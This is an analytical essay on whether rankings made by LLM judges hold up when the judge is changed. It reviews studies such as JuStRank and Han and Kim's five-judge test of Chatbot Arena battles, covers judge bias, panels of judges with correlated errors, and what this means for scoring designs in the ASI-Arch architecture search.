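Double counting does more harm when the judge's score repeats one measurement more than the other, because it then also amplifies that measurement's noise. Suppose a candidate no better than DeltaNet scores one point higher on the benchmark average by chance, which is not unusual with a sampling error of about 0.8 points. With the slope of k = 20 assumed earlier, that point raises the benchmark term by 0.135. If the judge adds one point to its own score in response, the judge's term rises by 0.111. The lucky answers then count for 82% more than they should.

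The designers could measure this effect by giving the judge the same code with slightly altered results. Ratings for elegance or novelty should not change when the benchmark average rises by a point. If they do, the simplest solution is to remove the results from the prompt, since judging elegance doesn't require a benchmark score. The judge could then no longer flag results that look too good for the design that produced them, but a separate check could do that without adding anything to the fitness score.

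## Does the ranking survive a change of judge?

Many researchers expect a ranking to be more stable than the individual verdicts behind it. This is true when a judge's mistakes affect all models equally, because the mistakes then cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Two judges that are often wrong about single answers, in different ways, can then still produce the same correct ranking. But a bias towards particular models does not cancel out, and judges differ in which models they favour, so changing the judge can change the ranking.

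### When errors cancel

Suppose model A truly beats model B in 52% of comparisons, and the judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random. It then reports a win for A in 80% of A's real wins and 20% of its real losses:

0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.512

A still leads, but by 1.2 points over an even split instead of 2. The number of verdicts needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting A's lead with this judge takes about 2.8 times as many verdicts as with an error-free one. The 95% margin of error falls to 2 points after about 2,400 verdicts and to 1.2 points after about 6,700.

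If the judge also dislikes A's style, and this lowers A's reported win rate by another 5 points, to 46.2%, then B ranks first. Collecting more verdicts would only make the wrong order look more certain. The random errors make this bias more likely to reverse a ranking, because they have already shrunk every real lead to 60% of its size. A 5-point bias against the better model would reverse any pair in which that model's true win rate is below 58.3%.

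A judge can even reverse two models without favouring either. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that when a judge treats every candidate the same way, its scores are enough to identify the right ranking on a two-level scale, but not on a scale with three or more levels. For example, a judge might correctly score bad answers 0 and good answers 2, but give mediocre answers, which deserve 1, an average of 1.6. If 60% of model A's answers are good and 40% are bad, it deserves an average of 1.2 and gets 1.2. If model B's answers are all mediocre, it deserves 1.0 but gets 1.6, so the judge ranks it above A.

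### Rankings by 48 judges

The largest test so far gives the hopeful argument fairly good support. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judge set-ups, made up of ten LLMs with four different prompts each and eight reward models. Every set-up scored the answers of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts. The study then compared the resulting rankings with the Chatbot Arena ranking, which covered 59 of those models.

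The best set-up was Qwen2.5-72B using five verbal grades from "very bad" to "very good". Its ranking had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, which still leaves about 145 of the 1,711 pairs in opposite orders. The tenth-best judge reached 0.78. These tau values slightly overstate how well the judges do, because each judge appears with the prompt and scoring method that worked best for it in this test.

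The choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM. Tau averaged 0.75 when the judge gave a number from 0 to 100 and 0.74 when it used verbal grades. It fell to 0.71 when the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed model, and to 0.68 when the score was the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the response was good. Rewriting the prompt may therefore change the ranking even if the judge stays the same.

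Some judges gave more lopsided results than people did. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Random errors would have pulled the stronger model's win rate towards 50%. Gera and colleagues suggest that differences in taste among human voters may make their combined win rates less extreme, or that the judges may rely on cues that mark the answers of strong models. The more decisive judges tended to rank models better (a correlation of 0.55 with tau). Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to rank them worse (−0.56).

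Most judges shared many of the same biases. They overrated a model called Athene-70B, often placing it first, and underrated GPT-4-0613, which ranked 27th by human votes but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Swapping one of these judges for another would usually have left both models misranked. However, the voters and the judges saw different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

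### Weak judges and close models

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of judges, some of them poor. Twelve LLMs ranked 18 models on two sets of prompts, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, and their rankings were again compared with Chatbot Arena's. The results here are Spearman rank correlations, which are usually higher than tau.

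When judging pairs of answers on Arena Hard, GPT-4-turbo produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.94 with the human one, compared with 0.28 for Llama 2 7B. On AlpacaEval, Llama 2 7B's correlation was slightly negative. The reply format could lower the correlation as much as a bad judge could. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.90 when it only had to choose the better answer, but 0.50 when it also had to state how much better the answer was.

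How the scores were combined mattered for this judge as well. When Llama 3.1 70B scored AlpacaEval answers one at a time, averaging each model's scores gave a correlation of 0.56. Converting the same scores into wins and losses on each prompt gave 0.88. Most scores were nearly identical, so the averages hardly separated the models, while the conversion kept small differences between answers to the same prompt. In *JuStRank*, by contrast, the method of combining scores made no significant difference on average.

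Gao and colleagues then calculated tau only for models with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that the human votes could not separate. Tau fell sharply for almost every set-up. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, it fell by 0.25 when the models were about 40 rating points apart (a win rate of roughly 56%). GPT-4o's tau for all pairs was about 0.75 when it chose between two answers, and a fall from there to 0.50 would mean that it ordered one in four close pairs wrongly.

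Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a similar pattern when LLMs rank texts. Han and Kim report that the paper shows disagreement is concentrated on pairs of similar quality, which limits its effect on the overall ranking. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, where swapping two neighbours moves each by one place, but less so for a model search, which has to choose among closely ranked models. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, argue that researchers usually validate judges under conditions unlike those of model development. Their own tests use models closer in capability.

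Picking the judge with the most accurate verdicts does not guarantee the most accurate ranking of models. Gao and colleagues ranked judges by how often they matched individual human choices, then by how well they ranked the models in the same dataset, and the two orders differed substantially. They can differ because accuracy measures only how often a judge errs, while the ranking of models also depends on which models those errors affect.

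### Five judges on the same 4,000 battles

Han and Kim tested the hopeful argument more directly, because their judges read the same answers that people had voted on. They took 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, covering nine models and 33 pairings, and had five LLMs judge each one. They counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer when the order of the two was swapped. They fixed their hypotheses and most of their methods before collecting the results.

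| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The median kappa was 0.22. This is low partly because the judges could call a tie and the sample included only battles where the voter had picked a winner, so every tie counted as a disagreement. Assuming voters chose the left and right answers equally often, Flash-Lite agreed with about 70% of the votes when it picked a winner, and Luna with about 54%.

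Flash-Lite's and Haiku's errors cancelled out much as they should if the hopeful argument is right. Flash-Lite disagreed with about three votes in ten but ordered only two pairs of models differently. But Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 across the judges, and it was 0.67. Even without Luna, it would have been only 0.78.

With only nine models, tau can't show whether a judge's errors are noise or bias. Each judge's tau was within the range that random errors at the same rate could produce. A comparison by developer is more informative. The table shows how many points higher or lower each judge scored a developer's models than voters did.

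| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developer's models, Haiku marked down its own developer's, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth. All five judges scored the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than voters did, so swapping judges would not have revealed that difference.

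Flash-Lite's lean is among the largest in the table, yet its ranking is one of the two best. This is probably because voters ranked Google and OpenAI models in the top four places and Anthropic models in the bottom three. Flash-Lite and Haiku lean the same way as the voters, which widens existing gaps between models, while Opus, Sonnet and Luna favour models near the bottom. If Google's models had been the weakest, Flash-Lite's lean could have reversed the order of some pairs.

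Part of the apparent lean toward Google and OpenAI may also not be bias. A judge that is less noisy than individual voters gives strong models higher win rates and weak models lower ones, which would look like favour for those two companies in this table. Gera and colleagues corrected for this effect when they measured bias, but these figures don't include that correction.

Luna's poor result may not be typical of the model, because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a low level of reasoning. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, but some models may depend on reasoning more than others.

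### Confirmation by a second judge

Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison using a judge from another company and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairings in which the human votes clearly favoured one model. They counted a judge's result as conclusive when the win rate from its verdicts differed significantly from 50%.

| Judges | Conclusions reached | Conclusions matching the votes |
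|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 of 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 of 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 of 23 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 of 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 of 23 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 of 23 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the votes, and 90% did when two judges agreed. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not improve accuracy, because each made only one error and it was the same one. Requiring Luna's agreement left conclusions for only 35% of the pairings, and those were right less often than Haiku's conclusions were without that requirement.

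Someone with only Haiku and Luna as judges would see that they rarely agreed, but would not know which one to drop. A small set of human votes would settle that more directly than a third judge would.

More verdicts from the same judge would not have helped much either. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts and checked how often each sample favoured the model that voters preferred. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairings. Individual human votes were noisier, and on eight pairings it took at least 50 of them. But Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reproduce the human order reliably at any sample size on 6, 8 and 16 pairings respectively. A biased judge would produce this pattern, and it fits Dorner and colleagues' finding that a judge's bias limits how much extra verdicts can help.

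The study is small, and it used one prompt and only low-cost judges when it compared companies. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

### Steadier rankings with an answer key

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports much steadier results. GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 13 models' answers to 100 university exam questions on a scale from 0 to 3. The judges' rankings had pairwise Spearman correlations of 0.847 to 0.900, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge makes little difference.

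Some of the contrast with Han and Kim comes from the choice of statistic. The same rankings have a tau of 0.69 to 0.78, which means that two judges order roughly 8 to 12 of the 78 pairs of models differently. These figures also compare judges with one another, while Han and Kim compared judges with voters.

The larger difference is that the judges in *LLMEval-Fair* had the correct answer in their prompt. They mostly had to check whether a response matched it, which left little room for taste. An Arena battle has no answer key, so each judge must decide how much weight to give to detail, tone and accuracy. There is also no answer key for an architecture before its full-scale training run, so judging designs is probably more like judging Arena battles, though this is an inference.

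Zhang and colleagues also report no family bias, meaning that judges didn't favour their own company's models, but their test doesn't establish this. Gemini scored Google's models 0.12 points above the average of the three judges, GPT-4o scored OpenAI's 0.08 above, and Doubao scored ByteDance's 0.07 below. Zhang and colleagues call these differences negligible, but 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 3 is 4 points out of 100, and many neighbouring models on their leaderboard are less than one point apart. The average also includes the judge's own scores, which makes the difference look smaller. Gemini scored Google's models 0.18 above the average of the other two judges, or 6 points out of 100. Gemini may be lenient towards all models, and the test can't distinguish that from favouring Google's.

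The human checks again show that judges can rank models similarly while differing in their individual verdicts. GPT-4o's scores had an average kappa of about 0.90 with human experts, but Doubao's and Gemini's were between 0.40 and 0.50, even though all three ranked the models similarly. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. A judge can pass the first test and fail the second because scoring every answer one level too low gives a perfect correlation but a poor kappa.

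### Panels of judges

If every judge has its own leanings, a panel of different judges might average them out, as Verga and colleagues proposed in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If n judges are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the panel is worth

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent judges. With r = 0 all n votes count, and with r = 1 the panel is worth a single vote.

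*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states a result in its title. By the formula, nine judges are worth two independent votes if r is about 0.44, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) is 2.0. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes. According to Han and Kim, Kohli found strongly correlated errors in a task where the judge decides whether one statement follows from another, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. In Han and Kim's own study, a majority vote of five judges had a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 of the two best judges.

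Asking one judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited eight judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, errors in repeated verdicts from the same judge had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts give as much information as 1.04 independent ones, and at 0.70 they give as much as 1.3.

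Yang and colleagues' predictions for all the single-judge panels support this. On LLMBar, a formula that assumed independent errors missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one that included the correlation missed by 0.8. Panels of different models also fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would have given. The paper illustrates the effect with the smallest Qwen3 judge, whose accuracy barely rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is a poor example, because a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with independent votes (about 43% with five).

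In Han and Kim's study, the three low-cost judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each of them picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. But each battle had only one voter, and if that person chose an answer that most people would reject, three good judges would all disagree with the vote. Across whole pairings, where such odd votes average out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. Arena's study of twelve judges has the same problem, since voters agreed with a unanimous panel only 60.6% of the time.

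A more refined approach estimates how judges differ instead of counting their votes equally. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does this by fitting a ranking model to the verdicts of 20 judges of varied size and quality. This can reduce the influence of a judge like Luna, but without trusted labels the model cannot detect a bias that all the judges share.

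LLM judges do sometimes share such a bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested systems that sort search results by relevance. Some used LLMs, and others were "Oracle" rankers, which the researchers had made worse by controlled amounts. Human judgments placed a selected group of Oracle rankers above every LLM-based one, and LLM judges completely reversed that order. The three largest judges, all from one model family, generally agreed.

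Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, although researchers sometimes rely on it. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) treats correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between three judges' scores as support for its judging method, though two of those judges were DeepSeek models. High correlations only make it less likely that the scores are mostly noise.

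### What agreement with voters proves

Most of these studies treat human votes as the truth. In Han and Kim's results, the cheaper Haiku matched voters better than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. The larger models may be worse judges, or they may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, a possibility Han and Kim mention but did not test.

An example shows how this could reverse a ranking. In 100 battles between models A and B, only A answers correctly in 30, only B does in 10, and their answers are equally correct in the other 60. B writes more attractively and wins 60% of the battles that people decide on presentation. If voters notice only half of the differences in correctness, they decide 20 battles on correctness, and A wins 15 of them. A also wins 32 of the 80 they decide on presentation, for a total of 47, so B ranks first. A judge with the same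 taste that noticed every difference would give A 54 wins and rank it first. The judge's verdicts would be more accurate, but its ranking would count as wrong when compared with the human votes.

A judge of correctness should therefore be tested against verified answers. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B's judgements matched human votes nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, but matched correctness labels far less well. Experts could help settle the question about Opus and Sonnet by checking the battles in Han and Kim's data where those two judges disagree with Haiku.

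### A second judge in architecture search

None of these studies had judges rate model designs, so applying their results to ASI-Arch is an inference. The hopeful argument depends on having many answers per candidate, and *JuStRank* averages scores across 500. ASI-Arch's judge gives each design one score, so an error in that score can't be averaged out. Scoring the same design repeatedly would help only a little if the errors are as strongly correlated as those in the audit by Yang and colleagues.

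The loss and benchmark terms would stay the same under a new judge, which gives the composite fitness some stability. Suppose the three terms are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The fitness scores based on each judge would then have a correlation of 0.83, but the two rankings of 1,773 candidates would share only about four of their top ten. With a correlation of 0.8 between the judges, they would share about six. The overlap would be larger if both judges' scores partly repeated the measured results.

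Changing the judge could affect the search considerably, because ASI-Arch draws its parents from the top ten. A change midway would also make early and late scores hard to compare, and a newer or larger model is not always a better judge. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, newer MiniMax releases were not reliably more accurate, and Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter model on one dataset (76.9% against 77.9%).

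The designers could measure the overlap by having two other LLMs score the saved candidates with the same prompt and anchors. This would probably be cheap even with longer prompts, since Han and Kim paid about $157 for tens of thousands of verdicts. The most useful candidates to retrain at a larger size would then be those that only one judge puts in the top ten, because their results would help show which judge predicts better.
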